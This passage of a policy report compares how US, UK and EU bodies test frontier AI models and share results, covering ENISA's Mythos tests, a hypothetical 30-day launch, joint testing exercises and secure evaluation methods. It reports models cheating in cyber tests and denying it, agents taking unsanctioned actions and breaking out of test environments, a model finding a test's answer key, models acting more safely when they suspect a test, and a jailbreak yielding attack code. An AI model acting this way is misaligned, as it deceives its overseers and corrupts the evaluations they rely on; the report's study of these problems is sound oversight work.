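In its July Action Plan, the European Commission separates testing a model as a security tool from evaluating it for compliance with the AI Act, and notes that the two need different skills and resources. The Commission's documents therefore don't support The Next Web's description of ENISA's work as one of the first clear examples of oversight under the Act.

Testing a security tool measures how well the model does a particular job, such as scanning software for flaws or responding to an intrusion, while an evaluation under the Act assesses what harm the model could cause and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it. Nobody has published the terms of ENISA's Mythos tests, but the agency's role and its interest in cyber abilities place them much closer to security tool testing.

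ENISA can still learn a lot about the threat this way. If Mythos 5 can break into a well-defended mock network, for example, ENISA can warn power companies about what an attacker with a similar model could do. It can also find out which defensive tasks the model does reliably and which still need a human expert.

But ENISA received the model after its release, so its findings could not change the decision to release it. Tests of hacking ability do not measure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. It could tell the AI Office, which has powers to act but began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web.

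The results also depend on whether ENISA's version has full or relaxed safeguards, which neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed. With full safeguards, refusals could hide some of the model's ability.

A regulator that evaluated the model before release could ask the developer to fix faults before customers were exposed to them, and could cover biology and loss of control as well as hacking. It would learn less about how the model performs in a particular hospital or bank, because that depends on the organisation's systems and staff. Its findings would also go out of date, as AISI's April results for Mythos Preview did within weeks. ENISA now has the same problem, because Mythos 5.1 may be able to do things that Mythos 5 cannot.

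### The Blueprint for structured access

The Commission's main response to its difficulties over Mythos is a planned "European Blueprint for structured access". Structured access means giving a restricted model only to vetted organisations, under conditions. In the Action Plan, the Commission complains that developers' criteria for choosing these organisations are often opaque and that the decisions are often made outside Europe.

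The Commission is writing the Blueprint with ENISA and intends it to set out criteria for giving different kinds of organisation access to restricted models. These include national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. Applicants would also have to meet security requirements, so that a model doesn't leak from an organisation with poor security. The Commission wants developers to give early notice of planned access programmes, and wants the organisations that get a model to share what they learn.

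This would have saved time in June, when ENISA and Anthropic had to work out security terms from scratch. A developer could also admit a group of European organisations through one process instead of negotiating with each. But the Blueprint will be guidance and will create no new duties for developers, so a developer that prefers its own list can keep it. Virkkunen told reporters that the Action Plan would come without new legislation, according to The Record, which describes the Blueprint as the plan's most significant measure.

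The Commission also promises contingency measures for cases in which a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access. The wording fits what happened in June. The Action Plan doesn't specify the measures beyond saying that they should define the EU's response. The EU can't force Anthropic to break an American export order, so useful measures would have to reduce the damage from losing access. For example, hospitals and power companies could keep a second model ready and test in advance whether it can do the same work.

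The Commission will look at joint procurement, in which member states buy access together, for frontier models needed for general use. A large joint contract would give a developer more to lose by cutting Europe off, but it would offer little protection against a US order, which the developer would have to obey.

The Blueprint is due by the end of 2026, and there was no public sign of it in early December. Even a good one would solve only part of the problem, because finding flaws faster does little good unless organisations also repair them. Help Net Security reported that, in an ENISA survey, 45 per cent of companies that manage IT services for other organisations took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. The Commission's hope that users will share what they learn also looks optimistic. The EU scores 26.3 out of 100 for information sharing among essential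 and important organisations in ENISA's index of national cybersecurity, far below its overall score of 71.5.

### The testing platform

ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, are building the secure testing platform that the Action Plan promised for the end of 2026. Energy companies, banks and hospitals will be able to try AI tools on "cyber ranges", which are simulated copies of real networks. A power company could check, without risking a blackout, whether a model would shut down the wrong machine during an attack. To save time, the Commission wants to reuse existing ranges and build new ones only for industries that have none.

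Participants will bring their own access to a model, pay their own costs and choose their own tools and methods. ENISA will decide who can use the platform and combine the results. This keeps the platform cheap, but an organisation without access to Mythos won't get it by joining. ENISA may also struggle to compare models if every participant tests them differently, because a poor result might come from a weak model or from a clumsy prompt.

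### Chinese and European models

The EU is also testing Chinese open-weight models, which no American company or agency can switch off. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relayed a Politico report in which EU officials discussed this work for the first time. Juhan Lepassaar, ENISA's executive director, said the agency was testing a couple of Chinese models. The JRC is comparing Chinese models with leading American and European ones to learn about their abilities, limits and risks.

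The JRC did not have to negotiate with the Chinese developers because anyone can download their models. It runs the models on its own secure computers, so it also does not have to settle what the developers can see. ENISA can use these tests to learn what criminals could do with the same models after removing the safeguards. A Chinese model that is somewhat worse than Mythos at hacking may be a more immediate threat to European hospitals, since far more people can use it.

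A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests of the Chinese models. The Commission also does not plan to use these models in its own daily work, which limits their value as a replacement if American models become unavailable again.

A European model would be easier to accept politically. In October an ENISA spokesperson said the agency was testing how well models from the French company Mistral find, repair and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Mistral had just raised €3 billion, and it presented its new Large 4 as the strongest open-weight model built outside China. But the Dutch government had written in August that no European model was comparable to Fable or Mythos. The week Mistral released Large 4, Politico reported that a large German technology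 company had dropped Mistral for Chinese open models.

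## Where the three systems fail to fit together

ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos is one example of a coordination gap, in which one government has knowledge of a model's dangers, or the access needed to discover them, and another government facing the same dangers has neither. The table compares the American, British and EU systems where these gaps occur. It leaves out ENISA, which tests models as security tools.

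| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements with CAISI; the June 2026 executive order, also voluntary | Voluntary agreements with AISI | The AI Act, binding on developers that supply the EU market; a voluntary Code of Practice |
| What triggers review | For CAISI, an agreement with the developer; under the order, a classified threshold for hacking ability | The developer offers a model and AISI chooses to test it | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission |
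| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; CAISI also tests after release | Before release if the developer agrees, otherwise after | Notice around the start of training; Model Report before launch; clear power to test only after launch |
| Risks covered | Hacking under the order; also biology and chemistry at CAISI | Hacking, biology, chemistry, autonomy, weak safeguards, effects on people | Systemic risks of all these kinds |
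| Open-weight models | Outside the August framework; CAISI can test them | AISI tests them, often after release | Full duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Who sees the results | The developer and US agencies; some results are classified | The developer and ministers; AISI publishes some | The AI Office, mostly in confidence |
| After a bad result | The developer may fix the fault; officials can press for a limited release or impose export controls | AISI suggests fixes but cannot stop a launch | Questions, then possibly an evaluation, fines, restriction or withdrawal |

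The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the NSA-led review to work as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. The EU's procedure is slower but has published steps.

### A launch in 30 days

Suppose an American company finishes a closed model on day 0 and plans to launch it in the US, Britain and the EU on day 30. The model comes from a new training run above the EU threshold and is very good at hacking. The company has agreements with CAISI and AISI and has signed the EU's Code. It also wants American infrastructure operators to have the model ten days before the public does.

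The company notified the AI Office of the training run months ago and sent its Safety and Security Framework some weeks later. On day 0 the office therefore knows that the model exists and how the company judges risk in general, but it has no test results and no access to the model.

That day the company asks the US government whether the model is covered and gives it a near-final version. The order's window ends when the trusted partners receive the model, so the government has it for 20 days, not 30. CAISI can test a version with reduced safeguards in the same period.

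American policy determines when AISI can start. If the company can share the model immediately, as developers could after the White House dropped its request in October, AISI can report on its automated tests between day 7 and day 14 and finish a round of expert probing between day 14 and day 28. If AISI has to wait for the Americans, as the White House asked in September, it starts on day 20 and its automated results arrive between day 27 and day 34, possibly after the launch.

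On day 12, American testers find a prompt that gets past the safeguards and makes the model write working attack code. They tell the company, which starts training a new filter. The White House order does not provide for telling other governments. CAISI could tell AISI under the 2024 memorandum if the law and the company's contract allow it, but a classified finding could be shared only through intelligence channels. The EU is not a party to that memorandum. The company could warn both the UK and the EU about the fault without passing on classified details of the test.

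If AISI finds the fault first, it tells the company, and it can brief CAISI and other allies as far as its agreements permit. The public would probably hear nothing before the launch. In January a member of parliament asked about early access to particular companies' models, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament. So an official in Brussels might not even know that a British test was under way.

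The trusted partners get the model on day 20. The June order directs American officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. A small American bank could therefore be using the model while AISI is starting its tests and the AI Office is still waiting for a report.

The Model Report reaches the AI Office on day 29, which the rules allow, leaving the office one day to read it and any attachments. The company should attach any available reports from outside evaluators, which could include one from a private testing firm and perhaps AISI's, but not a classified American one. The office also cannot freely pass the Model Report to CAISI or AISI, because the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential material with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement, and neither is a regulator.

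On day 30 the model goes on sale. AISI and ENISA can test the public version as customers, and the AI Office can clearly demand an evaluation. If the fault is still there, only the US government has a proven way to hold back the launch. Its limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days, until the clearance reported on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The UK government could only advise the company to wait. The Commission could try an emergency ban based on a document it had received the day before.

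### The same case with one fact changed

If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the American framework no longer applies, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreement. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. AISI could test early if the company agreed, and the EU's duties would all still apply. But withdrawal, the Commission's harshest remedy, would achieve little once people had downloaded the weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, and no government has a clear power to require it.

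If the developer is Chinese, the American and British systems lose early access, because both depend on the developer's cooperation. The AI Act still applies if the company offers the model in the EU. The Commission also sent its August requests for information to Chinese companies, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48.

In practice, governments test Chinese models after launch. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates, and AISI intended to test the model again once it could download the weights. Britain and the US were able to publish a joint result quickly in this case, probably because neither had an American company's secrets to protect. The Commerce Department has also considered trade restrictions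 on Chinese developers, according to Axios. Such restrictions would limit who in America uses a model but would not measure how dangerous it is.

If the company keeps the model for its own staff, there is no release date from which to count back 30 days. CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, and AISI could do the same, but both would need the company's consent. The AI Office might still have the notice from the start of training. But on a Commission official's reading, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the EU could act only after the model had got outside the company and affected the EU market.

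Company auditors may cover part of this gap. On 3 December, six American companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its announced milestones do not include sharing anything with a foreign government.

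### Five kinds of failure

**Classified results cannot be shared with allies.** An ally that learns of an American restriction may not learn the reason for it. In the 30-day case, if Washington asked the company to limit its launch, AISI could not tell whether officials had found a specific fault or were being cautious. It would not know what to look for in its own tests, and British ministers would not know whether to warn hospitals and banks.

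**The thresholds do not match.** The EU threshold would cover a very large model that is good at biology but poor at hacking, while the American order would not. A smaller model built for hacking could qualify in the US but fall below the EU's computing threshold, unless the Commission designated it. AISI can test either model, and it also looks for behaviour that neither threshold measures, such as cheating. In July it reported on whether five frontier models cheated in cyber tests. All five did, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

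**A third government can withdraw access.** A developer and a foreign tester can agree on everything and still have to stop, as ENISA and Anthropic did in June. The August framework might also contain limits. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments as unknown to outsiders. An American ban could also leave a developer unable to comply with both US and EU law. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation, but granting that access might break US export law.

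**Developers face repeated demands.** The company in the 30-day case deals with CAISI, the NSA-led review, AISI, the AI Office and an outside evaluator for the EU's Code, and will soon deal with an auditor under the White House accord. ENISA may make demands too, and the Commission plans to test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) warns that inconsistent access and evaluation processes could slow the release of tools that defenders need.

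These bodies do not agree on what they are asking for. RUSI, a British defence think tank, points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the EU's Code does not define the "appropriate access" evaluators should get. The American terms "trusted partner" and "preview access" do not specify a level of access either. Each company therefore has to negotiate its own arrangement, and one already in a dispute with Washington has little leverage. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

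**Some models reach nobody outside the US before release.** Mythos 5.1 is the best example, because neither AISI nor the AI Office had a clear right to see it. Europeans could still be harmed if someone stole the model or if one of its agents escaped from a test, since cyberattacks cross borders easily.

Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If more governments test each model, fewer of them depend on American results, but developers face more demands and a model could leak from more places. Relying on a single test reduces the burden on developers but makes every ally dependent on the government that runs it.

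### When two testers reach different results

There are few public cases of two governments testing the same model and reaching conflicting results. The best documented is still that of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Both institutes published their results, so outsiders could see the disagreement and look for its causes.

The evaluations of Kimi K3 and other Chinese systems show how much the choice of test can matter. Two other evaluations had put Chinese systems level with the best American models on cybersecurity, but the joint British and American assessment found a large difference on one difficult test, in which models had to turn flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, into full control of what the program runs. Kimi K3 did this in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network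 attack*.

However, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the same benchmark, which also gives credit for partial progress, against 24 per cent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network, but the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the two institutes concluded it could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had initial access to their networks. These results would be fairly reassuring to a government worried about browser exploits, but not to one worried about small businesses. The two evaluations that favoured Chinese systems may have covered other models or tasks, so they do not necessarily contradict the joint assessment.

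In the dispute over Fable 5, the Commerce Department treated Amazon's jailbreak as serious enough to justify export controls. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its own analysis. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A published assessment by a third body, such as AISI, would have given both sides common evidence to argue from.

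Testers can also see different behaviour because they set up their tests differently. Anthropic's review of its own test runs found that break-ins to other organisations' systems were very rare. After its August incident, AISI reviewed 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the 122 runs. The rates are not comparable, because AISI counted a wider range of actions and had loosened the usual restrictions on its agents. Such differences are a reason to have more than one tester, since behaviour that is very rare in one setup may be common in another.

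### Does the gap matter?

The strongest argument that this poor fit does not matter is that everyone uses the same model. If American testers find a fault and the company fixes it before launch, British and European customers get the repaired version too. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June, it protected users everywhere. Allies get these fixes without paying for a test, and the US government has better intelligence about attackers than most allies do. On this view, having three governments test the same model mostly wastes the developer's time.

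This works only if the single test covers the dangers the other countries care about, and if its findings lead to repairs. The NSA-led review covers only hacking. CAISI covers more, but its findings had little visible effect on the decisions in June. Repairing one model also does not protect organisations from other models with similar abilities. Britain used AISI's test of Mythos Preview to warn its companies about what was coming, which it could not have done with a secret American test.

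Supporters of separate testing argue that the duplication is useful because three teams with different tasks are less likely to miss the same fault. According to Parallel Parliament, the British government has said that AISI has tested more than 30 models and that its findings have led to changes before release. Separate tests are also harder to game than a single test shared by every government, which would be an attractive target. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models can "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without any change in the ability it is supposed to measure.

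This argument supports separate tests, but it does not justify governments keeping their findings from each other. Two independent tests catch more faults only if someone who can act on the results sees both. The developer often does, so much of the benefit remains under the present system. But a developer that receives a worrying result from one government and a reassuring one from another has a reason to rely on the reassuring one. A government that knew about both could ask why they differed.

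The duplication also seems to do less harm than its critics fear. The best-documented government delays of 2026, to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, came from Washington acting alone, not from several governments repeating each other's work. Small developers have more reason to worry because they have fewer staff to answer requests. But many companies with less advanced models would probably be exempt from review under the August framework, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

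The US government's claim to test models first is harder to dismiss. The companies are in its jurisdiction, and it has reason to secure American systems before foreign partners receive the models. Every extra copy or login also adds a risk of a leak. AISI's August incident, in which one of its agents submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, gives this worry some support. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the incident does not show that foreign testers pose a special danger.

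A short American head start would do little harm if AISI still had enough time to test. In the 30-day case, a five-day head start would leave AISI 25 days, enough for its automated tests and probably some expert probing, while a 20-day head start would leave it ten days. The security argument has little bearing on biology or chemistry, where patching American computers does not make the model safer to share. It supports a brief delay for cyber models much better than it supports withholding a model altogether, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

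The published accounts of Mythos 5.1 do not identify any harm that a British test would have prevented, which is a fair reason to doubt that the gap matters. But if nobody outside the US could look for a fault, nobody outside the US would have reported it. The gap probably matters least for closed models on general sale, which AISI usually gets in time and anyone can examine after launch. It matters most for restricted and internal models, where a mistake by the developer or by American testers might go unnoticed until the model had done damage.

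## What testers need before they can share or accept results

A government that cannot get hold of a restricted model could still rely on another government's test of it. But it would need to know how the other body ran the test, because two competent teams can get quite different scores from the same model. The clearest evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which has run three joint exercises since 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. The group called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it took its new name and Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. (DSIT is Britain's science and technology department.)

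### What has to match

Two bodies first need to be sure that they tested the same model, and a matching name and version number aren't enough to show this. A cloud provider may round a model's weights to save computing power, or limit how much text it can take in, and either can lower its scores. The network's guidance for outside testers, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises them to record the provider, the version and whether the safeguards were on. The problem is worse before a release because the developer may still be changing the model, so a result from day 5 may not hold for the version released on day 30.

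Both bodies also need to use the same tasks and the same scoring rule. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts at a task. One tester reports that rate. Another gives the model ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, which will happen about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) if the attempts are independent. Both results are correct, but the first indicates how reliable the model is, and the second indicates what an attacker who keeps trying could get out of it.

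Elicitation is harder to standardise, since a prompt that works well on one model can work badly on another. NAAIMES wants testers always to keep the scoring constant, but lets them vary prompts and settings to find the most a model can do. Two bodies that do this should expect different scores. The higher score is usually more informative, because the model has demonstrated at least that much ability.

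That holds only if the testers refined their prompts on one set of tasks and took the final score from another. Otherwise they may have found a prompt that happens to suit those tasks. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score.

Testers also have to give the agent the same computing budget. Their results aren't comparable if one tester lets the agent write twice as much text as another does before stopping it.

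### The three joint exercises

American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first exercise in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose easy public tests because they wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4 per cent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean, although all three teams had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

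The teams exchanged code and logs to find the cause. Their software had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

Prompting caused a larger gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The American team scored 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American team had asked the model for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time refining its instructions. No team had made a mistake, but a government that read only the British result could not have known that another team had scored over nine points higher with the same model.

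Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which ended in February 2025 and covered ten languages. The teams translated 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades looked fairly consistent across languages. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that human speakers disagreed with the grades in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. For the cyber tests, the teams applied a lesson from the first exercise and agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved time later.

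The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the US as a participant, although the cyber tests used CAISI's version of a public benchmark. Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of private data, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The larger of two models behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent.

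One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and another on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one task, they classed a request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. A body that relied on AI judges alone would often rate the same agent as safer than a body that paid people to check would.

AISI led the cyber tests. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. One model solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in Intercode but about 10 per cent of those in the harder Cybench. Changing the prompt made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance and barely affected the other's.

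In the joint exercise, doubling the computing budget hardly helped either model, whereas AISI's 2026 work found that a larger budget changes an agent's measured ability. The models may have been too weak to use the extra budget, since one of them often repeated a plan that had already failed. Testers therefore can't set one budget for all models and keep it for years.

Some failures were due mainly to faults in the test environment. Seah and colleagues searched the logs for signs of these faults, such as missing files and services that did not respond, and found them in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A stronger model might have worked around the faults, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

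### How many attempts are enough

Even with identical settings, a model will succeed on some attempts and fail on others. In the third exercise, about half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results over ten attempts. Suppose one institute sees three successes in ten attempts at a simulated attack, and a second institute sees six in ten. They may seem to disagree, but ten attempts leave a wide range of possible true rates. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of that range for small samples, is:

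(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Three successes in ten attempts give 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 per cent. Six in ten give about 31 to 83 per cent. The ranges overlap widely, so the second result does not clearly contradict the first. If the true rate were 45 per cent in both places, the two results would still differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time by chance alone.

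AISI got these same figures when it ran the 32-step attack with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and with a newer version in May. On their own, these figures are weak evidence that the newer version was better.

To tell a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, each institute would need about 42 attempts:

n = (1.96√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84√(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

The 0.45 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Smaller differences take far more attempts to detect. Distinguishing a 30 per cent rate from a 40 per cent rate would take about 356 attempts at each institute, which is hardly practical for a long simulated attack.

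Institutes that use the same model and settings can pool their attempts if they trust each other's logs. Nine successes in 20 pooled attempts give a range of about 26 to 66 per cent for the success rate, which is narrower than either institute could get from its own attempts.

Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts per task to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty in the average score. This is probably because their benchmarks contained dozens of tasks that varied widely in difficulty, and repeating the same tasks reveals little about how a model would do on others. Testers with a large benchmark should therefore add tasks, but more attempts are the only option when the test is one long simulation.

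### What the network produced in 2026

In February the members published eight points of agreement, such as reporting uncertainty and making tests repeatable. They also listed five open questions, including how much testers should disclose about their methods (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). In June Singapore and South Korea followed up the third exercise by jointly testing how agents leak private data during ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

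The guidance for outside testers followed in July and is the network's first agreed document on best practice. It covers existing automated tests but leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and most of what is specific to testing agents, which are the methods that matter most for a model like Mythos. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance also doesn't commit any member to accepting another's results.

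Canada's institute has proposed sharing different information with three audiences, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from the Canadian industry department, ISED. The public would get the evaluation's purpose, methods and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. Developers would get the details of each fault so that they can repair it. Trusted governments could receive sensitive material, including working jailbreaks, over secure channels. Under this scheme, AISI could learn exactly which prompt had got past a model's safeguards in an American test, provided the finding was not classified.

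### Protecting the model and the test

The tester risks exposing its questions if the company hosts the model, and the company risks exposing its weights if the tester hosts it. Contracts can forbid misuse of the questions or weights, but neither side can easily check that the other is complying.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a technical solution. The research institute AVERI, and then Singapore's institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The test ran inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides the data it is processing even from the computer's operator. Software from the non-profit OpenMined let each side submit its material and approve the code beforehand. The testers never saw the weights, and Google never saw the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,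 frontier-class AI model*.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method will be especially useful for governments and for cyber tests. It could ease American worries about leaks, since a foreign institute could test a model without holding a copy. But the trial used a small model and plain questions. An agent that works for hours with tools and a simulated network would be harder to fit inside an enclave. A tester who cannot see the weights also needs other proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers will get. Using an enclave would not satisfy an order like the June export directive, which restricted foreigners' access to the models themselves.

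Government bodies have only begun to use these tools. Anthropic and AISI tried OpenMined's software in 2024, using an old public model and public biology questions in place of the real material. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop ways to test when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay secret. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives national security as one of the reasons for secrecy, but reports no results.

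A simpler way to protect a test is for one trusted body to keep the questions and run the models. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026, at first for models that interpret images in fields such as genomics and public safety (MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*). Data providers submit questions, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model in the same way. But developers have to trust NIST with their models, which is a lot to ask when a model has not been released.

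Testers also have to contain the model, as the summer's break-outs from test environments showed. NAAIMES recommends switching off internet access when a test doesn't need it, which also stops a model from looking up the answers. For the fraud and data-leak tests in the third joint exercise, testers gave agents only imitation tools, so that nothing the agents did could affect the outside world. Some imitations were unconvincing. A fake search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the usual search commands, and several agents remarked that they were in a simulation.

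### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which test it was taking, a web-research test called BrowseComp, and found the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recounts this episode and adds that a later model, Opus 4.7, wrote that it suspected it was being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one of Anthropic's alignment tests.

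*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, measured whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the dangerous tasks in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the difference, a test in which the model was suspicious half the time would record unsafe behaviour in about 32 per cent of dangerous tasks, compared with 39 per cent in ordinary use.

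The cause is uncertain, though, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and make a model more careful. Suspecting a test also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that the correct response in a test might be to refuse, but then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

Counting such remarks will miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. NAAIMES acknowledges that measuring this unspoken awareness is an unsolved problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that awareness takes several forms, and that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless testers specify which form they measured.

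This is a particular problem for tests that governments share, because models can learn widely circulated tests in training. If American, British and European testers all used the same recognisable test, three good results would be little more reassuring than one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a tool that measures how easily models recognise a given benchmark as a test. Two AISI researchers helped to develop the tool, which works with any test written for AISI's Inspect software, so an institute could check a benchmark before proposing it to allies.

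A model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt mainly on results in which it behaved well or seemed unable to do something dangerous. It casts less doubt on alarming results, because a model that completes a network attack has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspected a test.

### What it would take to accept another body's result

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test results in place of its own. It would first need evidence that the other body is competent. To get it, both bodies could test the same public model and compare scores, as institutes did in the first joint exercise. Singapore's initial score of 89.9 per cent would have needed explaining, and the institutes were able to explain it by exchanging code. Testing a model well on school maths does not prove that an institute can test for biological weapons, so each field would need its own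 check.

Taking part in a joint exercise does not prove competence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. The paper gives the EU AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests others had designed. Before accepting the office's results, Washington or London might reasonably ask whether it could design its own tests.

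Testers' independence is harder to judge. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for outside testers who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, the companies should not own the testers, do other significant business with them or make their payment depend on the findings, and the testers should control what they publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between private testers and the companies they assess, which may make these conditions hard to meet.

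Government institutes easily pass the ownership test but face other pressures. AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for any access to their models. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and NIST (2026) says that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. An ally that received a reassuring result from CAISI would want to know whether officials had withheld a worrying one.

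An audit could answer part of that question. NAAIMES already advises testers to keep full logs, the exact version of their code and a record of the settings they tried and discarded. A foreign auditor could read a sample of these and repeat some of the runs. The American tests for covered models are classified, so the EU could not audit them this way, and AISI could do so only with American permission. Without an audit, accepting the results would require trusting the United States.

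Governments could start with the results that are easiest to check. If CAISI finds a jailbreak, AISI can confirm it within minutes by trying the same prompt on the same model, but AISI would have to repeat much of CAISI's work to confirm a report of no jailbreaks. It would therefore make sense to accept reports of a fault quickly and to ask for much more evidence before relying on a clean result.

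Even bodies that trust each other completely should keep some tests separate, because a fault in a shared test affects everyone's results. In the third exercise, the instructions for one Intercode task told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". The mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Three institutes using that task would have got similar scores and could have taken their agreement as evidence that the scores were right.

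A sensible compromise would be for institutes to share a small set of tasks, so that they can check whether their measurements agree, and for each to keep a larger private set that it designed itself. Outsiders couldn't inspect the private tests, so an ally would have to trust that they were good or send its own auditors, sworn to secrecy, to examine them.

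## Which agreements have been proposed and why governments have not joined them

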